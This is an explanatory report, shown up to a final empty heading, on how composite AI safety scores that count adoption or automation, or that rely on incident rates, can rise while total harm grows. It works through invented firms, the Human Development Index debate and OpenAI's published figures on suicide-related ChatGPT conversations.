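# Composite AI safety scores that rise with deployment volume

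## What a composite safety score is and how deployment gets into it

A composite score, also called a composite index, combines several separate measurements, called indicators, into one number or grade. Such scores are common outside AI. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160. In AI, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced an index that combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

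Some scores that people read as measures of AI safety or responsibility also count how much AI an organisation uses, or how much of its work is automated. Such a score can rise because the organisation deployed more AI, even if each use became riskier and the total harm grew. The rise may be deserved if the AI replaced a more dangerous way of doing the same work, but a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

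### Building a composite score

The OECD's manual sets out ten steps, and the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* explains them in plain language. For this report, they can be summarized as choosing indicators, putting them on one scale, weighting them, combining them and publishing the result.

Choosing indicators starts with deciding what the score should measure. The OECD complains that builders too often mix inputs with outputs. For example, an innovation index might add research spending to the number of new products, when only the products (or products per unit of spending) show how well a country innovates. A count of AI licences, or of staff who use a chatbot, is also an input, because it records activity without showing what the activity achieved. Both guides also recommend dividing by a measure of size, such as population, so that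 large countries don't score higher just because they are large. The European Commission suggests checking the finished score too, and treats a correlation above 0.6 with population as a sign of bias.

Indicators arrive as percentages, counts and yes-or-no answers, so the builder next puts them on a common scale, a step known as normalisation. A popular method is min-max:

normalised value = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

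Here x is an organisation's own figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures in the group. If the share of staff using AI runs from 20% at one company to 80% at another, a company at 50% gets 50 points. At this stage the builder also reverses indicators where necessary, so that a higher figure always means better performance. The right direction is obvious for accidents, but for adoption someone has to decide whether more is better, and the formula still produces a score if they decide wrongly.

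Then come the weights. In the simplest case the score is a weighted average:

score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Each I is a normalised indicator, and the weights w add up to 1. Most builders give every indicator the same weight, but that is still a choice, and the OECD calls weights value judgements whichever method produces them. In an average like this, a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another, which statisticians call compensation. The weights and scales together determine how large a gain on one indicator is needed to offset a given loss on another.

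Anyone building a composite score must also decide how to treat missing data. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani scores AI providers on how much influence people have over the AI systems that affect them, and gives credit only for practices that leave public evidence. Suppose one part of such an index has four indicators, and a company has published evidence on two of them, worth 1 and 0.5. Averaging only the known indicators gives 0.75. Counting the unknown ones as zero gives 0.375, and counting them as perfect gives 0.875. Mushkani publishes all three versions and recommends the lowest for procurement, where buyers want to be cautious. A company that discloses little scores badly on that version, even if its undisclosed practices are good.

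The result is published as a number, a grade or a stage. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, with 2.66 and a C+. A maturity model assigns each organisation a stage, from beginner to advanced. None of these formats shows which indicators changed.

People use these results for different decisions. eWeek treated the grades as a way to assess vendors, as a company buying AI would. The Future of Life Institute wants them to help policymakers and the public, and to put pressure on companies through their reputations. Journalists report the grades with a short note on method. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), for example, mentioned that only five of the nine companies had completed the institute's survey. Investors mostly encounter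 composite scores as ESG ratings, which assess a company's environmental, social and governance record or risks. A board might ask management to reach the next stage of a maturity model by a certain date. According to *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), governments allocate budgets and design national strategies with AI readiness rankings in mind, to the point where some "invest for the index".

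### Deployment, exposure and harm

A hypothetical chain of 100 pharmacies gets 100,000 questions a month from customers about their medicines. In January, a few branches use an AI assistant to answer some of them, and by December most branches do.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Branches using the assistant | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Questions the assistant answered | 10,000 | 60,000 |
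| Of these, answered with no pharmacist involved | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong answers from the assistant that reached a customer | 20 | 180 |

Deployment volume is how much people use an AI system. Here it is the number of questions answered, which rose from 10,000 to 60,000. For other systems it might be users, conversations, miles driven or machines in operation. The adoption rate is the share of people, teams or organisations that use AI, which here rose from 20% to 80% of branches. The automation rate is the share of tasks or decisions that machines handle instead of people, which rose from 5% to 50% of all questions. These figures needn't move together, because a branch that uses the assistant once a week counts as much towards the adoption rate as one that relies on it all day.

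Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the opportunity for harm. The incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. If every answer could do harm, the chain's incident rate rose from 2 to 3 per thousand answers. But perhaps 20,000 of December's questions were only about when the shop would open. Leaving those out reduces exposure to 40,000 and raises the December rate to 4.5 per thousand with the same wrong answers, so whoever decides what counts as exposure has a good deal of influence over the rate.

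Total harm is the incident rate times exposure. In December that comes to 3 per thousand times 60,000, or 180 wrong answers, nine times as many as in January. If analysts know how severe each incident was, they should weight incidents by severity, since a wrong dose for an infant matters more than poor advice about a cough syrup.

These figures leave out the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred if the chain had done the work without AI. If pharmacists get 4 answers in a thousand wrong, they would have made 240 mistakes on December's 60,000 questions, and the assistant has prevented 60. If they get only 1 in a thousand wrong, they would have made 60 mistakes, and the assistant has added 120. Some customers would never have asked a person, so their baseline is no answer, which has its own risks.

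Real figures are much harder to find. Surveys can supply adoption rates. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, cites OECD data in which 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI tools in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often each person used them. For volume, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, combines counts of active users, tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and spending on access to models, and each of these has gaps. Exposure is even harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely know how many decisions a system automates or how many conversations it holds. They also warn that a raw count of incidents depends on the scale of deployment, how often each use causes harm and how readily people report it, so the count may rise because a system is more harmful or only because it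 is more widely used.

### Four routes from volume to a higher score

Suppose a rating firm scored the pharmacy chain by averaging its adoption rate, its automation rate and a safety indicator that falls from 100 points for no wrong answers to 0 for ten per thousand. The score would rise from 35 in January to 67 in December, even though the rate of wrong answers increased and their total number grew far larger. Deployment volume can enter a score in four ways.

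1. The builder counts adoption as an indicator. Every new team or branch that takes up AI then adds points, whatever happens to safety.
2. The builder measures safety only per use. If use grows faster than the incident rate falls, the score improves while total harm rises.
3. The builder counts automation as a safeguard, on the reasoning that machines make fewer mistakes than people or catch more of them. Points then follow the share of work that machines do, whether or not anyone has checked that they do it more safely.
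4. Some points are open only to organisations that deploy AI or publish information about it. A company that decided against a risky system can't earn credit for monitoring that system, reporting its incidents or documenting its safeguards.

More deployment can also lower a score. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) subtracts points from a country whose government deploys types of AI system that the index classes as an unacceptable risk. Raw incident counts also penalize heavy users. It therefore matters whether deployment raises or lowers a score, and why.

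### Practices, outcomes and readiness

Whether adoption belongs in a score depends on what the score claims to measure, and there are three common candidates.

Safety practices are what an organisation does to prevent harm, such as testing, publishing policies and planning for emergencies. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their practices. Adeleke and colleagues assess countries in much the same way, looking at policies, the measures that implement them, civil society involvement and the wider conditions for responsible AI. Practices are evidence of effort, but a company with a good incident policy can still have many incidents.

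Safety outcomes are what happened to people, measured in rates and totals and ideally compared with a baseline. Most readers probably take "safety" to mean these outcomes, which are the hardest of the three to measure. Test results such as those of Artificial Analysis are closer to outcomes than a policy document is, because they record how a model behaved. But they only cover behaviour under chosen conditions and can't show how many people later came to harm.

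Readiness or maturity is how far along an organisation or country is in being able to use AI. Levy Yeyati describes readiness as the capacity to adopt, and lists adoption rates among its elements, along with computing infrastructure, skills and research. A readiness score should reflect adoption, because a country where hardly anyone uses AI is not far along in using it.

The three can diverge, both across countries and over time. Levy Yeyati compared seven indices of AI readiness and governance and found an average correlation of 33%, where 100% would be perfect agreement. The edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI then available correlated negatively (−0.44) with Stanford University's index of AI "vibrancy", which tracks research and notable models among other things. Differences in country coverage and timing account for some of the disagreement, so this is weak evidence that vibrancy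 and responsibility conflict, but decent evidence that one can't be used as a measure of the other. Whittaker's *AI adoption*, a law firm's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, relays the report's finding that the practices and governance meant to keep AI safe and fair are growing more slowly than adoption.

Many indices that include adoption do not claim to measure safety. The OECD says policymakers can use its OECD.AI Index to track "AI innovation and diffusion" (diffusion means the spread of use) and the promotion of trustworthy AI. It adds that the index is not intended as a ranking and does not measure overall readiness or digital maturity. The misinterpretation often comes later, when a journalist, sales department or other reader sees "trustworthy" in the description and takes a high score to mean that a country's AI is safe.

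California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars are a well-documented case of data being misread as a safety ranking. The state required companies testing the cars to report each time the automated system gave up control or the human driver took it back. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the state never meant these reports as a safety comparison between companies, which test on different roads and in different ways. Because of those differences, even accurate reports can be the wrong basis for a ranking.

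The literature has no settled name for scores that rise with deployment, but two terms that Lin and colleagues use come close. "Construct mismatch" means reading a measurement as if it were some broader quality, which fits adoption that readers take for safety. "Exposure mismatch" means comparing counts of events without accounting for how many opportunities there were for them. It fits less well, because heavy use makes a system look worse than it is in their examples, while it makes the deployer look better in the scores discussed here.

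## How adding adoption to safety lets one offset the other

When a score counts adoption as an indicator, higher adoption lets safety decline by a calculable amount before the score falls. Most builders combine the indicators in a weighted sum.

### A firm whose score and incidents both rise

An invented firm has 10 million tasks a year that a machine could do. A rating agency scores the firm on automation and safety:

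score = 0.4 × A + 0.6 × S

A is the percentage of eligible tasks that the firm has automated. S is a safety indicator, which the agency calculates from r, the number of incidents per million automated tasks:

S = 100 × (1 − r / 50)

A firm with no incidents gets 100 points for safety, and a firm with 50 incidents per million gets none. Safety has the larger weight, so the score looks cautious.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
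|---|---|---|
| Automation rate (A) | 20% | 70% |
| Automated tasks | 2 million | 7 million |
| Incidents per million tasks (r) | 10 | 15 |
| Safety indicator (S) | 80 | 70 |
| Score | 56 | 70 |
| Total incidents | 20 | 105 |

The Year 1 score is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56, and the Year 2 score is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 70 = 70. Each automated task became 50% more likely to cause an incident, and the firm had more than five times as many incidents in total. It lost 6 points for safety and gained 20 for automation. (People might have made even more mistakes on the same tasks, but neither indicator measures that.)

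Suppose a competitor automated only 20% of its tasks and had no incidents. It would score 68, below the firm with 105 incidents, and could overtake that firm only by automating more.

### Why a weight is an exchange rate

Ten more points of automation add 4 points to the agency's score. One more incident per million lowers S by 2 points and the score by 1.2. Ten points of automation therefore offset about 3.3 extra incidents per million in the score (4 / 1.2). Automation rose by 50 points between the two years, enough to offset almost 17 extra incidents per million. The incident rate could have risen from 10 to 26.7 per million and the score would still have been 56, but the firm would have had about 187 incidents instead of 20.

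Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, give the general rule. They define the substitution rate as the amount that one indicator must gain to make up for a loss of one unit on another, with the score unchanged. To derive it, suppose that S falls by one point and A rises by k points. Each indicator has a marginal weight, which is the change in the score when that indicator rises by one point and everything else stays the same. In calculus this is a partial derivative, written ∂. For small changes, the score therefore moves by

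k × ∂score/∂A − ∂score/∂S

Setting this to zero gives the substitution rate:

k = (∂score/∂S) / (∂score/∂A)

In a weighted sum, the marginal weights are the weights themselves, so k = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A 1.5-point gain in automation offsets a one-point loss in safety, whether the firm has automated 5% of its tasks or 95%, and whatever its safety record.

The number of incidents in this example is A × r / 10, so when the firm automates more, its incident rate has to fall to keep total harm the same. At 70% automation, the rate would have to drop from 10 to about 2.9 per million to keep the total at 20, but the agency's formula allows it to rise to 26.7. The formula's exchange rate therefore has the wrong sign for tracking total harm, and no positive weight on automation would correct that. A small enough weight would limit the damage, but the score would fall between the two years only if the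 agency gave automation less than one sixth of the total weight.

Most builders give the largest weights to the indicators they think matter most, rather than treating weights as exchange rates between indicators. Munda and Nardo cite 2003 OECD advice to weight by importance, and argue that it is inconsistent with adding the indicators up. They say that importance belongs to the thing being measured, while an exchange rate depends on the units.

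Their example is an index of sustainability in which 100 million euros of extra GDP make up for a loss of one percentage point in protected species. For a country of a million people, that is 100 euros per person. If the builder switches from total GDP to GDP per person, the weight on GDP has to become a million times larger relative to the weight on species to keep the same trade-off. Normalisation doesn't solve the problem. If the builder divides each figure by that of the leading country, the 100 million euros come to 0.001 of the largest GDP, but the 100 euros come to about 0.003 of the highest GDP per person, so the weights still have to change by a factor of three.

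The argument is sound, though a weight can still express importance in a narrower sense. The agency's weights imply that cutting incidents from 50 per million to zero is worth one and a half times as much as going from no automation to full automation. That judgement is meaningful, but it's probably not what people mean when they say that safety counts for 60%. The confusion also appears in teaching. Kovacic's slides for a European Commission training course list both meanings, calling relative importance "explicit importance" and the trade-off "implicit importance".

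Munda and Nardo accept the weights in a sum only if they are derived from trade-offs. The builder describes two cases that differ on two indicators, then adjusts one case until both seem equally good. For the invented firm, the builder would decide how many extra incidents per million are acceptable in exchange for ten more points of automation. Someone who cares only about safety would accept none, so the weight on automation would be zero. The method is laborious, and Munda and Nardo suspect this is why few builders use it.

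Munda and Nardo recommend a kind of majority rule for builders who want weights to express importance. The builder compares two countries on every indicator and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each does better. By that rule, Year 1 beats Year 2 by 0.6 to 0.4. But Year 1 would win by the same margin if the incident rate had risen only from 10 to 10.1, because the rule ignores the size of the differences. Munda and Nardo acknowledge this drawback.

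Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, coined the term "mashup index" for a composite whose builder can choose the variables and weights freely, limited only by the available data. He complains that such indices seldom make the trade-offs between their components explicit, even when a lot depends on them. The World Bank used one to allocate its cheapest loans, with a weight of 0.68 on governance. A score that mixes AI adoption with safety fits his definition well, since there is no established theory of how much adoption is worth how much safety.

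### Replacing the sum with a geometric mean

The usual remedy for compensation is to multiply the indicators instead of adding them. In a weighted geometric mean, each weight becomes an exponent:

score = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × … × Iₙ^wₙ

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, explain the attraction with two countries. One scores 0.5 on both of two indicators, and the other scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. An arithmetic mean gives both countries 0.5. A geometric mean gives the unbalanced country zero, because nothing can make up for a complete failure. They want this property, which they call limited substitutability, because a wellbeing index combines needs such as health and income, and being rich doesn't fully make up for being ill.

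For the invented firm, the formula is A^0.4 × S^0.6. The score is about 46 in Year 1 and exactly 70 in Year 2, when both indicators are 70. The score therefore rises by about 24 points with the remedy, compared with 14 without it.

The reason is that the substitution rate now depends on where the firm starts:

k = (0.6 / 0.4) × (A / S)

In Year 1, A is 20 and S is 80, so k is 0.375, meaning that 0.375 points of automation make up for one point of safety, compared with 1.5 under the sum. Ten more points of automation would offset about 9.5 extra incidents per million, almost three times as many as under the sum. A geometric mean puts the most weight on the lowest indicator, which is automation for a safe firm that has barely started to automate.

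Stronger versions of the remedy make this worse. The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family called generalised means:

score = (w₁I₁^p + w₂I₂^p + … + wₙIₙ^p)^(1/p)

The weights add up to 1, and the lower the parameter p, the harder it is for one indicator to make up for another.

| Method | p | Year 1 | Year 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (weighted sum) | 1 | 56 | 70 | 14 |
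| Geometric mean | approaches 0 | 46 | 70 | 24 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 36 | 70 | 34 |
| Minimum (the lowest indicator) | approaches −∞ | 20 | 70 | 50 |

A geometric mean helps once automation is no longer the weaker indicator. Suppose that in Year 3 the firm automates everything and the incident rate rises to 24 per million, for a total of 240 incidents. The weighted sum rises again, to 71.2, while the geometric mean falls to 67.5. The geometric mean therefore offers some protection against firms that have automated heavily and neglected safety, but none against firms that start out safe and automate quickly, for which a warning would be most useful.

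The geometric mean also gives low scores to firms that automate very little. A firm that automated 1% of its tasks without an incident would get about 16 points from the geometric mean and 60 from the sum.

All of this follows from including adoption. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues treat their indicators as formative, meaning that the indicators define what the index measures, so adding or removing one changes what it measures. Penalising imbalance makes sense if every indicator is something people need enough of. A country needs both health and income, but a firm doesn't need to automate more to be safe. A minimum applied only to the safety indicator would work very differently from the one in the table.

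### How scales and spread change an indicator's influence

The agency decided that 50 incidents per million should earn zero points for safety, and this choice matters as much as the weights. If it had chosen 100 per million and kept the published weights of 40% and 60%, the score would have risen from 62 to 79, and ten points of automation would have cancelled 6.7 extra incidents per million instead of 3.3. With these weights, and safety points that can't go below zero, the score would not have fallen between the two years under any limit, however strict.

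Min-max normalisation takes the endpoints of the scale from the best and worst performers in the data. Suppose the agency rates a group of firms whose incident rates lie between 5 and 15 per million, apart from one firm with 500. Automation in the group runs from 0 to 100%. The firm with 500 incidents per million scores zero for safety, and all the others score about 98 or more. An increase from 10 to 15 incidents per million lowers a firm's safety score by about one point. Ten points of automation would cancel 33 extra incidents per million, ten times as many as on the original scale, solely because the group includes that one firm.

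Even on a fixed scale, an indicator's influence on a ranking depends on how much it varies between firms. If every firm had the same safety score, safety would have no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an indicator's influence by how much the variance of the final scores would shrink, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. For a weighted sum of uncorrelated indicators, this is

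influence of indicator i = wᵢ²vᵢ / (w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ)

where v is the variance of each indicator. They imagine a dean who judges staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the result. Teaching and administration account for 11% each (the paper prints 1/63 for these, but its formula gives 1/9).

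Something similar could easily happen with adoption and safety. Some firms have automated almost nothing and others most of their work, while their incident rates may all be fairly low. If automation had a standard deviation of 25 points and safety had one of 5, and the two were uncorrelated, automation would account for 92% of the variance in the agency's scores, despite its weight of 40%. A firm would still need 1.5 points of automation to offset the loss of one point of safety, but the differences between firms' scores would mostly reflect how much they had automated.

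Correlation has a similar effect. In another version of the dean's example, all three indicators have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, so each of those two has almost three times the influence of publications. An AI index with separate indicators for licences, weekly users and automated tasks would probably have this problem, because organisations that score high on one tend to score high on the others.

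Paruolo and colleagues checked six indices and found that a component's influence on the score hardly ever matched its stated weight. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a survey of recruiters had a weight of 10% and the ratio of teachers to students had 20%. Yet holding the recruiter survey fixed would have reduced the variance of the scores by 54%, against about 20% for the teacher ratio. They also found that builders often can't fix this by adjusting the weights, because the components are correlated in ways that prevent any set of positive weights from producing the intended balance.

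### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The best-known argument about hidden trade-offs between the components of a composite score concerns the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the index, switched it from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that a high score on one component would no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

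In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2010) objected that the index's new formula had sharply reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries, and that most users wouldn't notice. An index that includes both income and life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life, which is the extra income per person that would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. He calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) that this price was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of the country's average income, and $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion) gives a price of $8,800 for Qatar. The price was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

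Zimbabwe's price was so low for the same reason that the invented firm gained so much from automation. Its income was close to the minimum on the UNDP's scale, so its income indicator was near zero, and under a geometric mean a small gain in income raised its score a lot. *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* (Ravallion) calculates what the country would need to catch up with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which ranked second from last. Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years if it improved only health, or 41 years of schooling per person if it improved only schooling. If it improved only income, it would need $240 per person, about halfway between the two countries' incomes. Ravallion doubted that the UNDP meant to advise Zimbabwe to neglect health care and schools.

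Rodríguez, the UNDP's head of research on human development, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not of welfare. On this view, the trade-offs don't put a value on life and show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. A longer version of the paper also defends limiting substitution, because a country in the middle of an HIV epidemic should give health more priority than it did before, and an arithmetic mean can't express that. Ravallion answered that the UNDP had dropped the old formula because of its trade-offs, so it could hardly call the new ones irrelevant. He agreed that the old formula had been a poor choice, but preferred the Chakravarty index, which also limits substitution and has less extreme trade-offs.

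Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that they produce less sensible rankings. He proposed changing the assumptions responsible for each problem and asking the public what the trade-offs should be. In an earlier background paper for the UNDP, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* (Zambrano, 2011), he found that the methods mostly rank countries the same way, and that the HDI fits its purpose better where they differ.

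The UNDP still uses the geometric mean, but it now caps the income that counts toward a country's score at $75,000 per person (*HDR25 Technical Notes*). Qatar was above that cap in 2023, so more income there could not make up for a lost year of life. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale.

I think Ravallion was right about the trade-offs, since any index that combines income with life expectancy has to set a rate of exchange between them. Rodríguez's defence is still reasonable for the HDI, because income helps people do more with their lives. That defence wouldn't work for a safety score that includes adoption, unless someone could show that more adoption makes people safer.

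Zambrano's findings also suggest that a plausible ranking is weak evidence that the trade-offs are acceptable. The trade-offs matter most when an organisation is trying to raise its own score. Under the geometric mean, the invented firm could raise its score from 46 points to about 53 by eliminating every incident in Year 1, or to about 61 by doubling its automation at the same incident rate, which would double the number of incidents.

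## Incident rates that fall while total harm grows

A score can leave adoption out altogether and still improve while an organisation does more harm, if its safety indicator is an incident rate. Total harm also depends on exposure and severity:

total harm = exposure × incident rate × severity

Severity is the average harm per incident, in whatever unit the analyst can measure, such as money lost or days in hospital.

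Suppose a company's AI system handled 2 million tasks last year and caused 10 incidents per million. This year it handled 9 million tasks and caused 5 per million. The rate halved, but the number of incidents rose from 20 to 45. The hypothetical rating agency from the two-year example would raise the company's safety indicator from 80 to 90.

Use grew 4.5 times, so the rate would have had to fall to about 2.2 per million to keep incidents at 20. If use doubles every year, the rate has to halve every year to keep total harm constant. Some AI products have grown about that fast. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. With eight times as many users, the harm per user would have to fall by 87.5% for the total to stay the same.

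An increase in severity can also cancel the improvement. If people start to trust the company's system with more important work and the average incident does twice as much damage, harm per task doesn't fall. Total harm is 4.5 times as large, but an indicator that counts every incident equally still shows the rate halving.

### When the mix of tasks changes

An average incident rate can also fall when no task has become safer. For example, another company might do both easy and hard work, with the easy work growing much faster.

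| | Year 1 tasks | Incidents per million | Incidents | Year 2 tasks | Incidents per million | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 million | 2 | 2 | 8 million | 3 | 24 |
| Hard | 1 million | 40 | 40 | 1 million | 50 | 50 |
| All | 2 million | 21 | 42 | 9 million | 8.2 | 74 |

Both kinds of task became more dangerous, and the average rate fell by about 60%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the overall rate is an average of the separate rates, weighted by each kind's share of the tasks:

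overall rate = (share of easy tasks × easy rate) + (share of hard tasks × hard rate)

Easy tasks went from half of the work to eight ninths of it, which pulled the average towards the easy rate.

The usual correction is to hold the mix of tasks constant, which epidemiologists call standardisation. If half of the tasks had still been easy in Year 2, the overall rate would have been 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 = 26.5 per million, up from 21. Applying the Year 2 mix to both years gives a rise from 6.2 to 8.2. The size of the increase depends on the mix, but whenever the incident rates for both kinds of task go up, any fixed mix will show a rise. If one kind gets safer and the other more dangerous, the company can appear safer or more dangerous depending on the mix chosen. Standardisation also requires recording which kind of task each incident came from, and "hard" may cover several kinds with very different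 risks.

In a case like this, volume improves the score directly. If the company had added 10 million trivial, harmless tasks in Year 1, its rate would have dropped from 21 to 3.5 per million with the same 42 incidents. Counting each step of a ten-step task as a separate task would cut the rate to a tenth of its value.

A company that shifts its mix of work toward harder tasks can also look more dangerous on average, even if it has become safer at every type of task.

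### Suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

OpenAI introduced its findings by reporting a 65% to 80% reduction in the rate of responses that fell short of the behaviour it wants. Journalists led with counts instead. The subtitle of Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people", including those who seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and ABC7 News put its count in the headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The rates and counts are compatible, but they leave very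 different impressions.

The rate also depends on the denominator. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is a third of the figure for users, even though it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones. The message rate would fall further if everyone else sent more messages about recipes and homework, even if people in distress behaved and were treated exactly as before.

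The number of users has since grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million in February, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied that by the 2025 share to get 1.35 million people a week. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than 1 billion weekly users, which would give 1.5 million people at the same share. But both calculations rely on the 2025 share. The February update gave no new one, and OpenAI had warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially. If the share has since fallen to 0.12%, a billion users would give the same 1.2 million as before.

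The share is uncertain because such conversations are rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of them. A system that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would flag about 800,000 of 800 million users by mistake. The system also misses some people, and OpenAI didn't publish its error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

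These figures measure prevalence among users, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and a good response may have helped some of them. Even a single case can be hard to classify. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her family and therapist but told ChatGPT about them before she died. The chatbot had recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

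Estimating harm would also require knowing at least how often ChatGPT responds badly in these conversations and how often a bad response makes things worse. OpenAI reported that the rate of bad responses had fallen by about 65% compared with the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025, but it did not give the rate itself.

A 65% reduction leaves 35% of the original rate, so the number of bad responses falls unless the number of these conversations grows about 2.9 times. According to Tech.eu, OpenAI expected 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and a year later it had about 1.4 times as many. If the improvement lasted and these conversations grew in line with users, ChatGPT was giving roughly half as many bad responses as before. The total therefore probably fell over that year, although this relies on OpenAI's own estimate. There is also some disagreement about what a bad response is,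 as clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Test results don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and said that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News nevertheless took the remaining 9% to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week would make the same mistake.

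OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) is even harder to convert into an estimate of harm. It reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't give the starting rate. If the improvement is relative, safe responses could have risen from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth.

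### How much a clean record proves

More use does provide evidence, which belongs in a safety assessment. A system with no incidents in a thousand uses might be very safe, or it might not have been used enough for a failure to appear. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects that never appear in a trial, and they use a simple formula called the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

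If each use has a probability p of causing an incident, and uses are independent, the probability of no incidents in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A true rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time is ruled out at 95% confidence. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = −ln(0.05), or almost exactly 3. The upper limit on the rate is therefore

p = 3 / n

After 100,000 uses without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million. The system could therefore still be more dangerous than one with a known rate of 10 per million. Ruling out a rate of 10 per million would take 300,000 uses without an incident, and ruling out 1 per million would take 3 million.

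The number 3 depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6, so the same 100,000 uses would rule out only rates above 46 per million. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests that being able to choose the level may matter for pilot studies, which are usually small.

Higher volume also makes the estimated rate more precise when there have been incidents. In the first example, 20 incidents in 2 million tasks are consistent with a true rate between about 6 and 15 per million. The next year's 45 incidents in 9 million tasks narrow that range to 3.6–6.7 per million.

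All of this assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If an AI company detects one incident in ten, its 100,000 uses without a detected incident rule out only rates above 300 per million. User complaints are particularly weak evidence of a clean record, because most people who get a wrong answer may never realise or report it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

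The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limits are much weaker. If 2,000 of the 100,000 uses involved children, the clean record rules out only rates above 1,500 per million for them. And if the company replaces the underlying model, the old record may be weak evidence about the new model.

A score based on these upper limits would favour large deployers to some extent. A company with 10 million clean uses could rule out incident rates above 0.3 per million, while a newcomer with 10,000 could only rule out rates above 300 per million. The newcomer may well be safer, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Still, a buyer has good reason to be more confident in the larger company. The larger company's higher score reflects stronger evidence, and the benefit of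 additional clean uses shrinks as the record grows. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 clean uses lowers the limit by 270 per million, but going from 100,000 to a million lowers it by only 27.

### Choosing between rates and counts

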